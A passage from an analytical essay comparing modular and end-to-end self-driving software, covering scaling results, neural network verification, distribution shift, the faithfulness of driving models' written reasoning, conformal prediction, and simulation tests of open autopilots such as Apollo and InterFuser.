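Waymo trains several parts together. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects quickly. Another part, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text), helps with unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the first part may find nothing in the way, while the second can suggest another route. A third part takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, and generates a path.

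The parts pass each other long lists of internal numbers, as in a single network, along with readable descriptions of objects and roads. Training adjusts every part in response to errors in the final path. If the self-driving car turns too late because perception underestimated an oncoming car's speed, training can correct perception as well as planning. A separate safety system checks the path before the car follows it.

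Sifakis and Harel's description of Waymo as a developer of end-to-end systems based solely on machine learning is therefore misleading. Waymo says its model supports full end-to-end training, but it claims advantages over both "pure end-to-end" and modular designs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects a network that turns raw pixels directly into steering commands, because it is hard to understand how such a network makes decisions. Sifakis and Harel make almost exactly the same objection. Waymo's software may have changed since they wrote in 2023. Its present design is close to the kind of hybrid they recommend, but more of its decision-making is learned than they would like.

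Waymo also has a commercial reason to criticise simpler designs, since its rivals hope to use them to catch up. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". The vision-language model in Waymo's own system could hallucinate too, which may be one reason Waymo lets it give hints but keeps it away from real-time control.

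Alpamayo 2 Super outputs a written explanation of its path, as Alpamayo-R1 did. It can also output a named manoeuvre, such as "yield" or "change lanes", which a conventional planner could carry out. NVIDIA says these outputs help engineers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action, though that depends on whether the explanation reflects how the model actually chose the path. NVIDIA's commercial driving software runs a conventional stack alongside the end-to-end one.

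XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, has tried driving models with and without a language step. In April 2025 it announced a model with 72 billion parameters that could reason step by step in the cloud and train smaller models for its cars. That November it presented a new version that goes from images to actions without putting the scene into words. If the newer version drives better, that would suggest that the language step hurts driving more than it helps. The words might still help engineers investigate a crash.

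### What the builders hope to gain

The usual first argument is that separate parts lose information. In the left turn, perception's best estimate of the oncoming car's speed might be 50 kilometres per hour, with 70 also plausible. If perception passes on only the 50, the planner makes the turn. If it also passed on the uncertainty, the car could wait. Engineers can add a field for uncertainty to a modular stack, but they have to think of every such field themselves. A jointly trained system can pass on any information that proved useful in training.

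Joint training also makes each part better suited to driving. When engineers train perception by itself, a 20 km/h error in another car's speed counts the same whether that car is approaching or driving away. During the turn, only the error about the approaching car is likely to cause a crash. Joint training gives more weight to errors that make the planned path worse. This is a strong argument against training the parts separately, but jointly trained parts can still produce outputs that people can read, as Waymo's do.

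Developers also say that hand-written rules don't scale. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes that the old modular approach was much easier to debug, but says Tesla gave it up because "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted by Understanding AI). A rule for overtaking a cyclist, for example, has to weigh her comfort against the delay to the cars behind, and the answer changes with the width of the road and the weather. Waymo likewise says that a collection of small specialised modules turns into "modular spaghetti" that engineers can't maintain at scale, and it now prefers a few large models.

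Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, give two reasons for the shift from modular to end-to-end systems. End-to-end systems cost less to develop, and they reduce the risk that parts which work well separately will fail together. Li and colleagues then test whether these systems fail in the same ways as modular ones.

The most ambitious claim is that a learned driver keeps improving with more data and a larger network, with no need for anyone to write more rules. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides, says that performance rises with model size and data, and also with the amount of computing done while the model runs. NVIDIA has published results for three generations of Alpamayo that allow a rough check:

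| Model | Parameters | Training video | Open-loop error | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 80,000 hours | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 80,000 hours | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 115,000 hours | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

For the open-loop error, each model generated six paths for each of 1,434 difficult recorded situations. NVIDIA measured the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six over 6.4 seconds. This measure is generous, because a car has to choose one path without knowing which will turn out best. The closed-loop score (higher is better) comes from 913 real scenes reconstructed in AlpaSim, where a model's mistakes affect what happens next.

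The results give little support to the idea that size alone brings progress. Between the last two models, the number of parameters more than tripled and the amount of training video grew by over 40 per cent, yet the open-loop error fell by only half a centimetre. The closed-loop score rose, but the ranges overlap, so the difference could be chance. The big improvement came between the first two models, which are the same size and learned from the same amount of video. NVIDIA had replaced the underlying vision-language model and added reinforcement learning, and either change could explain the improvement. Alpamayo 2 Super also does jobs that its predecessors don't, such as labelling video, so some of its extra capacity may have gone into those.

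KE:SAI's network has 68 million parameters and learned from about 1,800 hours of public recordings, in less than a day on a single machine with eight processors. KE:SAI reports that it outperforms Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim with less than a hundredth of their parameters. This result calls for some caution, because KE:SAI ran the comparison itself and its training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes. Still, a company with a hundred times as much data would have to show that the extra data improves its driving. The extra data may help mostly with events so rare that 913 scenes contain few of them, in which case detecting the benefit would require much larger tests.

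Finally, end-to-end developers hope to enter new cities quickly. Waymo prepares a detailed map before it opens a service, and says this lets it offer driverless rides from the first trip. It treats the map as one more input, but somebody has to make it and keep it up to date. Wayve argues that its single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. This is plausible for skills that change little from place to place, such as following a lane or waiting for a pedestrian, but less so for local customs at junctions.

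KE:SAI's network did about as well as the best comparable published systems on six benchmarks without separate tuning for each, which earlier fully open systems had needed. But some of its training data came from the same collections as the benchmarks, so this is only weak evidence of how well it would drive in an unfamiliar city. A better test would leave every recording from one city out of the training data, then compare how often the car needs help there and in a city that was included. If the car did worse in the new city, the developers could add local recordings a little at a time and measure how many hours of them it needed to catch up. A company could use that measurement to estimate how much less it would spend on its second city than on its first.

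## What guarantees can be given for a learned driver?

When a company retrains its driving network for a second city, it changes the same weights the car uses in the first. The car may well drive better in both cities, but that is hard to guarantee. Although researchers can prove a good deal about small networks, they can prove very little about the larger ones that drive cars.

To guarantee how a network behaves, engineers need a property precise enough to check, such as a minimum amount of braking, and a set of inputs over which the property should hold. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues observe in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) that a learned component's surroundings are often too complex to reduce to a clear set of inputs. Engineers also need a method for checking the network that runs in the car. If a company shrinks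 a large teacher network into a small student and stores the student's weights at 4 bits each, a proof about the teacher doesn't apply to the student.

### A proof about two neurons

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Here is a made-up network with two of them. It receives the gap to the car ahead, x, in tens of metres, and outputs braking, y, in metres per second squared:

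h₁ = ReLU(3 − x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = 2h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that the car brakes at 1 m/s² or more at every gap from 10 to 30 metres. Tests at 10, 20 and 30 metres give 4, 3 and 2 m/s², but leave infinitely many gaps untested. She can cover them all by passing the whole interval through the network and calculating the lowest and highest values that each step could produce.

| Gap | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on braking |
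|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 m | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
| 10 to 20 m | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 2 to 5 |
| 20 to 30 m | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |

The lower bound in the first row is zero, which is too weak for the proof. That bound assumes h₁ and h₂ can be zero at the same time, but h₁ reaches zero only at 30 metres and h₂ only at 10. Splitting the interval in half removes most of this slack and raises the lower bound to at least 1 in each half, which completes the proof.

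She could also track how h₁ and h₂ depend on x. Neither ReLU cuts anything off between 10 and 30 metres, so y = 5 − x, and the braking is between 2 and 4 m/s². In larger networks, many ReLUs cut off some of the inputs but not others. Each of these has two cases, so 30 of them give up to about a billion combinations. The best tools put straight-line bounds around these ReLUs and split them into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

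The proof covers only the stated gaps. With a car 60 metres ahead, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 5, so this network brakes at 5 m/s² when it doesn't need to. The proof also assumes that the gap given to the network is correct. If perception gets the gap wrong, the network's braking is correct for that gap but may be wrong for the real one.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

Researchers compare such tools at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The results below are for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on five of those sets. "Broken" means that the tool found an input that violates the property.

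| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advice on avoiding aircraft | 13,000 each | Rules about which way to turn, given five measurements | 139 proved, 47 broken, of 186 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes, from one pixel to all of them | 17 proved, 1 broken, of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to every pixel | 125 proved of 200 |
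| Traffic-sign classifiers | About 1 to 2 million | Label survives small changes to every pixel | None proved, 43 broken, of 45 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | Much smaller than the original | At least one box still finds the object | 61 proved of 72 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its design as well as its size. VGG-16 has twice as many parameters as KE:SAI's 68-million-parameter driving network, but it is a simple design that labels one picture at a time. Vision-language models are transformers, which are much harder to bound, and the 2-billion-parameter backbone of NVIDIA's in-car model is about 26,000 times larger than the larger of the two transformers in the table. The score of 125 out of 200 on the transformer problems understates what the tools can do, because the team that set the problems had removed the easy ones. In January 2026, VNN-COMP ran a tutorial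 that gave vision-language-action models as a reason to work on verification, but none of the 2025 problems included one.

Most of the problems also cover only a single output. A driver's output changes its next input, so a proof about driving has to account for that loop. Sasaki (2026) describes a sister competition for closed-loop systems. VNN-COMP itself had 12 problems of this kind, in which the property must hold in every state within given limits, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. The networks had at most about 4,000 parameters, and the problems used only two to six numbers to describe the machine and its surroundings.

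The tools can be wrong too. Every problem in one set of 50 contained a hidden violation, but one tool reported 12 of them as proved and another reported 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A proof for a car would have to allow for the rounding in the car's computer.

### Why a stable label doesn't mean a pedestrian has been seen

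In the transformer problems, each colour value in the picture may change by up to 1/255, which nobody would notice. These problems again test pointwise robustness, which doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that labels a photograph of a pedestrian "empty road" can still pass. The two transformers labelled only about 60 per cent of their ordinary test pictures correctly.

A single step by the pedestrian also changes the picture by far more than 1/255. Another set of problems in the competition lets the camera move, in some cases by only a hundredth of a millimetre. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 140,000 times that distance between one image and the next.

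The most promising alternative in the competition varies meaningful properties of the scene instead of pixels. A second network, called a generator, makes small pictures of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance. The tool then checks that the distance estimated from each picture is close to the chosen one, over a small range of distances and of settings that vary the surroundings. Three tools settled all 21 problems, proving 9 and disproving 12. This is much closer to what a car needs, but the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can make. If it never makes a vehicle on its side, for example, the proofs don't cover that case. Engineers now rely on the generator, instead of the requirement, to define what a vehicle is, which makes the definition easier to use but no easier to check.

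### When the road changes, and when the network does

Kuwajima and colleagues note that developers usually split one collection of data into training data and test data. A good test score then shows that the network works on more data from the same collection, but how the score relates to performance on the road is unknown or merely assumed. One traffic-sign network in the competition, trained on German signs, classified 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, but 88 per cent of Belgian signs and 82 per cent of Chinese ones, even though its developers had excluded types of sign that don't exist in Germany. The network is small, and a larger one trained on signs from more countries would presumably do better, at least in those countries.

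Researchers call this distribution shift. It can also happen when the car stays in the same area, as roadworks, new vehicles and new habits make the roads less like the recordings. Developers respond by retraining, which causes another problem.

Suppose the developers notice that the two-neuron network brakes needlessly at 60 metres, and they retrain it. The new weights ignore h₂, so y = 2h₁. The needless braking stops, but the car no longer brakes at 30 metres, and it brakes at less than 1 m/s² at every gap above 25 metres. The earlier proof was correct, but it applies only to the old weights.

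One round of training can adjust nearly every weight in a large network, so engineers can't be sure that any part of the car's behaviour is unchanged. With ordinary software, they can at least compare two versions line by line, though small changes cause surprises there too. A driving company can rerun all its tests on the new network, and it should count new failures separately from old ones. If the old version failed 100 scenes and the new one fails 60, the update may have fixed 40, or it may have fixed 90 and broken 50 that used to work.

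Engineers can also try to prove that the old and new networks give similar outputs for the same inputs. This proof is also hard to produce for large networks, and retraining is only useful if it changes the network's behaviour somewhere. The miles that the old version drove are still some evidence about the new one, since the two probably drive alike most of the time. Deciding how much to discount that evidence takes judgement, and a company that wants to launch an update has an incentive to discount it only slightly.

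### Right for the wrong reason

A network can pass its tests by relying on something that usually accompanies the right answer. Suppose that in 95 per cent of recorded stops at a red light, another car had already stopped ahead. A network that brakes only for brake lights gets 95 per cent of these stops right and scores the same on test recordings from the same roads, but it runs the light whenever its car arrives first. More recordings of cars arriving first would help, but somebody has to suspect the shortcut before looking for them. Researchers did spot one such shortcut, the copycat problem, in which a network repeats the car's current speed.

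Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing one thing in a scene and leaving the rest alone. Chembu and colleagues count an object as a cause only if the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration or heading would have been different without it. They prepared reference paths for 1,000 questions about altered scenes, showing how a car should drive if, for example, the light had been red. Most of the models either overreacted to the change or kept to nearly the same path.

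They also compared driving models with the general-purpose models that share their language backbones, and found that training for driving had lowered scores on the causal questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. They attributed the spread to differences in what developers had rewarded in training. The answer key deserves some caution because another AI model drafted the causal diagrams it is based on, and human reviewers had to correct 46 per cent of them.

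### Do a driving model's written reasons determine what it does?

If a model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, an engineer could use that sentence to catch a shortcut, provided that the sentence reflects why the car is slowing. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* explains that it might not, because in some designs the text and the path both come from the same internal numbers, and the path doesn't depend on the text.

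*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, from October 2026, tests this directly on four models. The researchers keep the camera images fixed and change the model's own reasoning before it produces a path. They delete the text, replace it with dots, reverse the decision in it, or paste in a decision from another scene. A reason for stopping for a pedestrian might become a statement that the road is clear. Since any change of wording can nudge the path a little, they also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and subtract that effect:

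effect of meaning = change in path after the false text − change in path after the rewording

The effect was small compared with that of blanking out the cameras. In a second experiment, covering 425 cases across three of the models, the researchers erased from the images the object that a model had named as its reason, then had the model reason and plan again. They conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving.

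Blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, so a sentence could matter a lot and still matter less than the camera images. The result is also partly reassuring, because the car should ignore the text if the cameras show a pedestrian and someone has edited the text to say that the road is clear. Ignoring it makes the model safer in this case but makes its written reasons less useful as explanations.

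*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports results from VLADriveBench, a benchmark that tests models in the CARLA driving simulator. The reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 did shape its actions, while that of a model called ORION did not. The October experiments, by contrast, found only a weak link between reasoning and actions in Alpamayo 1.5. The difference might arise because small changes to a path add up over a simulated drive, but nobody has shown that this happens. The ORION result is less surprising, because its planner receives a list of internal numbers and never the finished text.

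*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* separates reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. Developers have mostly rewarded reasoning that improves the driving. When the researchers also trained a planner to give faithful reasons, their measure of faithfulness was 18 per cent higher than with training on path error alone and 4 per cent higher than with the best existing method, with little loss in driving performance. Faithfulness may therefore depend partly on what developers train for. Until they train for it, an engineer should treat a written reason as a guess about the cause and test it. If the model says it is slowing for a pedestrian, for example, the engineer can remove the pedestrian from the input and check whether the car still slows.

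### Guarantees with a percentage attached

Conformal prediction turns a network's single answer into a range that contains the truth with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds for a network of any size, because the method uses only the network's outputs.

Suppose engineers want a 95 per cent range for the speed of an oncoming car. They collect 99 new cases in which they know the true speed, and rank the network's errors from smallest to largest. The 95th is 12 kilometres per hour. When the network next estimates a speed of 50, the self-driving car uses a range of 38 to 62. At 62, an oncoming car 100 metres away arrives in 5.8 seconds. That leaves less than a second to spare after a five-second turn, so a cautious self-driving car waits.

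The guarantee assumes that the new case and the other 99 are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 cases could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked from smallest to largest, so the chance that it is among the smallest 95 is at least 95 per cent.

This assumption fails easily on the road, for example when the car moves to a new city or the weather changes. Successive images from one drive also aren't exchangeable with images from many separate drives. The car's own choices cause a subtler failure. It turns left only when the oncoming car seems slow, so it underestimates that car's speed more often when it turns than it does on average.

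Even where the assumption holds, the 95 per cent is an average across all conditions. The range could contain the true speed 99 per cent of the time in most conditions but only 59 per cent of the time on rainy nights, and still average 95 per cent if one case in ten is a rainy night. The method also needs much more data at the confidence levels that safety engineers want. For a failure chance of one in a billion per estimate, they would need about a billion cases with known answers to get a useful limit.

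In his 2026 paper, Sifakis asks for failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour in safety-critical tasks and says AI components cannot currently achieve them. This is slightly overstated, because a network might already be that reliable in some narrow task, though nobody has a way to show it.

A company can also try to detect inputs unlike the training data. Kuwajima and colleagues describe a monitor that records which neurons are active on familiar data and raises an alarm when the pattern during driving differs too much. Engineers can control how often it raises false alarms on familiar roads. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means six alarms a minute, so they would have to set the rate far lower, which would make the monitor miss more unfamiliar inputs. They can't guarantee that it will catch any particular one. The moon might produce nearly the same pattern as a yellow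 traffic light, which would explain why the network confused them. What the car does after an alarm depends on the safety software around the network.

Engineers can also look inside the network. They can cover parts of an image to see which part changes the output, or train a small program to read the oncoming car's speed from the network's internal numbers. If covering the sky makes the network stop reporting a traffic light, they have found a fault. But being able to read the speed shows only that the numbers contain it. To learn whether the network uses it, engineers have to alter those numbers and see whether the car's path changes. Inspection can reveal faults but can't show that none remain, and engineers have to repeat it after retraining because the same information may now be in different numbers.

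### Human drivers are opaque too

People get driving licences even though nobody can verify their brains and they often give sincere explanations for choices they made for other reasons. Opacity alone should therefore not disqualify a learned driver. A network is in some ways easier to examine than a person, because engineers can show it the same junction a million times and change only the colour of a pedestrian's coat.

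Sifakis replies that people act intentionally, understand the norms they live under and bear the consequences of breaking them, whereas current AI systems don't. This is a good reason to make sure somebody is held responsible for a crash, but a company can take responsibility even if nobody can interpret its neural network.

The stronger reply is that vehicles running the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 vehicles a day pass a confusing temporary sign. If one human driver in a thousand misreads it, about ten do so every day. Now suppose all the vehicles run the same software, and there is one chance in a thousand that it misreads the sign. The expected number of misreadings is still ten a day, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that no vehicle misreads the sign and a 0.1 per cent chance that all 10,000 do.

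A shared fault is also easier to repair. The company can stop the fleet after the first few mistakes and correct every car with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers. This works well if the cars misread a sign that thousands of them pass in a day, but much less well if the fault appears only in the first snow of winter, because every car in the city then encounters it within the same hour.

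## Do modular and end-to-end autopilots fail differently in tests?

A simulator can reveal a shared fault before it appears on the road. It also lets testers put both kinds of driving software, or autopilot, into the same situation and compare what happens. Sifakis, with Changwen Li, Rongjie Yan and Jian Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested four modular autopilots this way and then four end-to-end ones, all with publicly available code. Both kinds tend to crash when the car switches from waiting to going.

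### Making a crash count

A tester can easily make any car crash in a simulator, for example by having a lorry cut in three metres ahead at motorway speed. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "false rejection" for tests that fail a car for something it could not have handled. This seems to be common. A manual check of 192 crashes produced by a testing tool called AV-Fuzzer found that the scripted cars around the autopilot were at fault in 151. Another method, which placed scripted cars at random and kept their speeds constant, produced 1,109 crashes, and the scripted cars were at fault in all of them.

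The opposite error is false acceptance, where a car passes by luck. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car approach a merge at the same speed, and they collide only if their distances from the merge differ by ten metres or less. The ego vehicle starts 50 metres away, and the tester places the other car at random within 200 metres of the merge. An autopilot that ignores the other car will pass nine tests in ten. Li and colleagues therefore want a car that doesn't change its speed to fail every test.

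Their own method, critical configuration testing, is meant to avoid both errors. The testers measure how quickly the car can brake and accelerate, then use the conditions from Bozga and Sifakis's theorem to place the other vehicles in a critical configuration, where a safe action is only just possible. Every moving car in the simulation runs the same autopilot, so a crash counts against that autopilot whichever car causes it.

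### One merge, from waiting to going

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Apollo, the open driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Suppose Apollo is driving a car at 36 kilometres per hour, 17.3 metres from a main road, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop. Another car is approaching on the main road at the speed limit of 80 kilometres per hour, and a third is stopped in the lane beyond the merge.

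The ego vehicle can always wait at this position. It can go safely only if both the approaching car is far enough away to meet the theorem's clearance condition and the ego vehicle can stop behind the stationary car from the speed it reaches at the merge.

Given Apollo's acceleration figures, the ego vehicle would reach the merge in about 1.6 seconds, travelling at 11.7 metres per second. The approaching car covers 35 metres in that time and needs about 60 more to stop. So the ego vehicle may go if that car is at least 95 metres away and the stationary car is at least 22 metres past the merge. The testers vary both distances around these values to find the distances at which the autopilot switches from caution to progress.

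When the ego vehicle starts from rest at the merge, the approaching car needs only its own stopping distance, 59.5 metres. Apollo left a larger margin, waiting whenever the car was 85 metres away or closer. At 95 metres it could merge safely. At 90 metres the outcome depended oddly on how far ahead the stationary car was. Apollo merged safely when that car was 5 to 30 metres ahead, waited when it was 35 to 85 metres ahead, and drove into the approaching car in all eight cases with 90 metres or more of clear road.

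Those eight were Apollo's only crashes in 1,002 merging cases. A tester who placed cars at random could easily have missed them, and Apollo could have avoided all eight by waiting.

### What the four modular autopilots did

The other three modular autopilots were Autoware, which is an open-source project, and the ones built into two driving simulators, CARLA and LGSVL. Li and colleagues ran 14,506 cases and found a defect in 3,962 of them, or 27 per cent. Adding up their results for each autopilot gives these totals:

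| Autopilot | Cases | Collisions | Rule violations | Blockages | Software failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4,654 | 23 | 517 | 212 | 667 |
| Autoware | 2,269 | 184 | 331 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA's own | 3,294 | 395 | 348 | 0 | 0 |
| LGSVL's own | 4,289 | 803 | 482 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the rule violations happened at yield signs, where the ego vehicle and the approaching car were in the junction at the same time or the ego vehicle stopped inside it. Half of the yield-sign cases ended in a violation or a collision. LGSVL's autopilot also failed all 53 traffic-light cases. In most of these, it set off on green, the light turned yellow, and it braked too late to stop before the junction, so it waited in the middle. All of Apollo's software failures and blockages happened during lane changes. Autoware never changed lanes, so it had no defects of this kind.

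The testers chose hard cases, then added more wherever the autopilot's behaviour switched between waiting and going, so the 27 per cent is not the chance of a failure on an ordinary drive. An autopilot that switches back and forth also gets more cases. Apollo had 2,688 lane-change cases and Autoware had 381, so the percentages for different autopilots are not strictly comparable.

### What the four end-to-end autopilots did

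Li and colleagues then applied the method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. MILE's network outputs steering and acceleration directly, while the other three output a path. LMDrive uses a large language model, and InterFuser has an extra model-based module that adjusts its speed.

InterFuser's merging results look much like Apollo's, but at shorter distances, because InterFuser never drives faster than 5 metres per second. When it approached the merge at 4 metres per second with the other car 5 metres away, it nearly always waited. With the other car 10 metres away and at least 40 metres of clear road beyond the merge, it always merged safely. With the other car 7.5 metres away and the same clear road, it pulled out and was hit by the other car in 64 of 65 runs.

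The two groups compare as follows:

| Manoeuvre | Modular | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | All four could wait safely and go safely | All four could do both, but Transfuser and LMDrive sometimes ran off the road |
| Changing lanes | Autoware never did it | Transfuser, MILE and LMDrive never did it |
| Crossing at a yield sign | Three could wait safely | None could wait safely |
| Crossing at traffic lights | Three could both stop and cross safely | InterFuser and MILE never stopped, Transfuser always stopped, and LMDrive failed throughout |

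Transfuser was right to stop at the lights. At its top speed of 4 metres per second, it could not have cleared the 20-metre junction before the cross traffic got a green light.

LMDrive's failures were the most basic. It couldn't change lanes even on an empty road. At junctions it often turned right when its route went straight on, and it sometimes ended up on the pavement. Li and colleagues didn't see the modular autopilots stray from their routes or onto the pavement like this.

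They also found that all four end-to-end autopilots sometimes failed a case after passing a harder one, and that among the modular autopilots only Apollo generally did this. They conclude that the two groups have similar overall failure rates and are "indistinguishable" in their ability to handle critical situations. That seems too favorable to the end-to-end autopilots, which had the same trouble with timing as the modular ones and more trouble staying on the road, following a route and obeying lights.

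### Was it a fair comparison?

The modular autopilots had a big advantage because the simulator gave them the positions and speeds of other vehicles and the colours of the traffic lights. The end-to-end autopilots had to infer these from simulated camera images, in most cases combined with lidar. Some of the gap between the two groups' results may therefore come from perception, which the tests of the modular autopilots left out.

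This also means that bad perception can't explain any of the modular failures. With perfect information about the cars around it, conventional planning software still crashed the car or broke a rule in thousands of cases. The results are at best indirect support for conventional decision-making with AI confined to perception, although Li and colleagues cite them in its favor. Conventional software is easier to debug, but these four autopilots show that it can still have these faults.

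The testers also controlled randomness differently for the two kinds of autopilot. For the modular autopilots, they fixed the random settings and switched off features that made results vary. Because CARLA can produce slightly different sensor data for the same scene, they ran each end-to-end case five times, usually without such controls. In one merging case, InterFuser waited once, merged safely twice, hit the other car once and was hit by it once. This variation is alarming, but nobody knows how much the modular autopilots would have varied with their usual settings.

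Four autopilots of each kind is also a very small sample. LGSVL's autopilot crashed in 32 per cent of its merging cases and Apollo in less than 1 per cent, although both are modular. With so much variation within one group, testing four different autopilots of each kind could easily have changed the comparison.

All eight are open systems, and they are no longer new. The LGSVL version dates from 2021, and the papers describing the end-to-end autopilots came out between 2022 and 2024. Li and colleagues accept that commercial autopilots are probably built with more care. Their results can't be used to rank Waymo against Tesla, or to tell how a car with a current network would handle the same merge. NVIDIA's scores for its newer Alpamayo models are averages over hundreds of scenes, so they don't show how those models would handle it either.

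### Why the CARLA Leaderboard gave a different picture

The developers of the four end-to-end autopilots had already published scores from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public test in which a car follows long routes through simulated towns with 100 to 200 other vehicles. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes 90 per cent of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8.

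Li and colleagues ran the four autopilots on four sets of Leaderboard routes. These are the averages for a set called Longest6:

| Autopilot | Route completed | Combined penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 80% | 0.70 | 55.8 |
| Transfuser | 90% | 0.57 | 51.2 |
| LMDrive | 24% | 0.81 | 19.5 |
| MILE | 91% | 0.21 | 19.3 |

LMDrive and MILE have almost the same score, but MILE finished most of its routes with many incidents, while LMDrive had few incidents because it usually didn't get far.

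The Leaderboard also deducts points from the ego vehicle for every crash, regardless of which vehicle caused it. Background vehicles caused 25 of the 104 crashes in ordinary traffic. Transfuser came second overall even though it caused the most crashes in ordinary traffic. On Longest6, it also crashed in 5 of the 43 left turns across oncoming traffic.

Li and colleagues say that some other crashes were hard to avoid, because a scripted pedestrian walks at a constant speed and can walk into the side of the car. That is true of individual crashes, but it can't be the main reason MILE crashed so often. In the 116 cases on Longest6 where a pedestrian stepped out, MILE crashed in 55, InterFuser in 4 and Transfuser in 2. Most of MILE's crashes were probably avoidable, at least by a slower car.

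The two test methods differed most at merges. The Leaderboard recorded no merging crashes for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, while critical configuration testing produced them with all four autopilots. On the Leaderboard, background vehicles start from rest at random places, so they rarely reach a merge at a moment that makes a crash likely.

But the Leaderboard also revealed failures that critical configuration testing missed. InterFuser and MILE were nearly perfect in the critical configuration tests at traffic lights. Each test began as the light turned yellow, when the right decision was usually to keep going, so they passed by ignoring the lights. On the Leaderboard, both autopilots also drove through lights that stayed red.

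### The Chinese test of 36 cars

In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi tested production cars in staged hazards with driver assistance switched on. News reports said the tests involved 36 cars, 15 hazard scenarios and 216 crashes. If every car met every hazard once, there were 540 runs, and 40 per cent of them ended in a crash. However, 216 is also exactly six runs for each of the 36 cars, so the figure may be the number of test runs, misreported as crashes.

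Even a correct crash count would be weak evidence about architecture. The cars had different sensors, brakes and software, and their makers publish few details of how the software works. A car's separate emergency braking might also have prevented a crash regardless of what the main driving software was doing. To isolate the effect of architecture, testers would need to run modular and end-to-end software in the same car, with the same sensors, and repeat each hazard several times.

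These are Level 2 systems, and if a car on sale drives into a staged roadworks site without slowing down, its owner has a good reason to keep watching the road. But to blame the software for the crash, the testers would also have to show that the car's brakes could have stopped it in time.

### What could a simulated mile cover?

Testers of ordinary software can measure coverage as the share of the program's lines that their tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because a single image runs almost all of the code. Counting miles driven is not much better, because it gives easy miles the same weight as hard ones.

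Li and colleagues suggest counting conflicts with other road users, and their outcomes, instead. Testers would first cover the types of road and junction, then the positions and speeds of the vehicles on each. Random routes cover the types of road and junction poorly. CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a car may drive for a very long time before it meets one. Counting crashes can also mislead. A tool called DoppelTest produced 52, but only four were distinct once the testers ignored cars that made no difference to the ego vehicle.

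Positions and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can test every combination. Testers therefore rely on two assumptions, which Li and colleagues call rationality and determinacy. A rational autopilot that passes a hard case also passes the easier versions of it, so one test at the limit can replace tests of the easier ones. Apollo violated rationality when it merged safely in one test but crashed in the same merge with more of the road ahead clear.

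A determinate autopilot that completes a manoeuvre safely can also complete it safely from any point along the way. Apollo's braking doesn't have this property. When Apollo brakes from 20 metres per second, it stops in 50 metres, and it travels the last 20.4 metres after slowing to 15 metres per second. But when a test starts at 15 metres per second, Apollo needs 31.7 metres to stop, because its braking builds up gradually from zero. A safe stop from the higher speed therefore doesn't show that Apollo can stop safely from the lower one.

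Testers could solve this problem by recording how hard the car is already braking as well as its speed, but they would then have another quantity to vary. Most of the eight open autopilots that Li and colleagues examined lacked at least one of the two properties, and they recommend designing autopilots to have both. That is reasonable advice for a planner with explicit rules but much harder to follow for a large network, though developers could at least search for violations and train against them.

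### Making rare dangers common, then correcting for it

Li and colleagues cite an estimate that showing that a car is safe through ordinary driving alone could take more than 11 billion miles. Importance sampling shortens the work by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then giving those results less weight.

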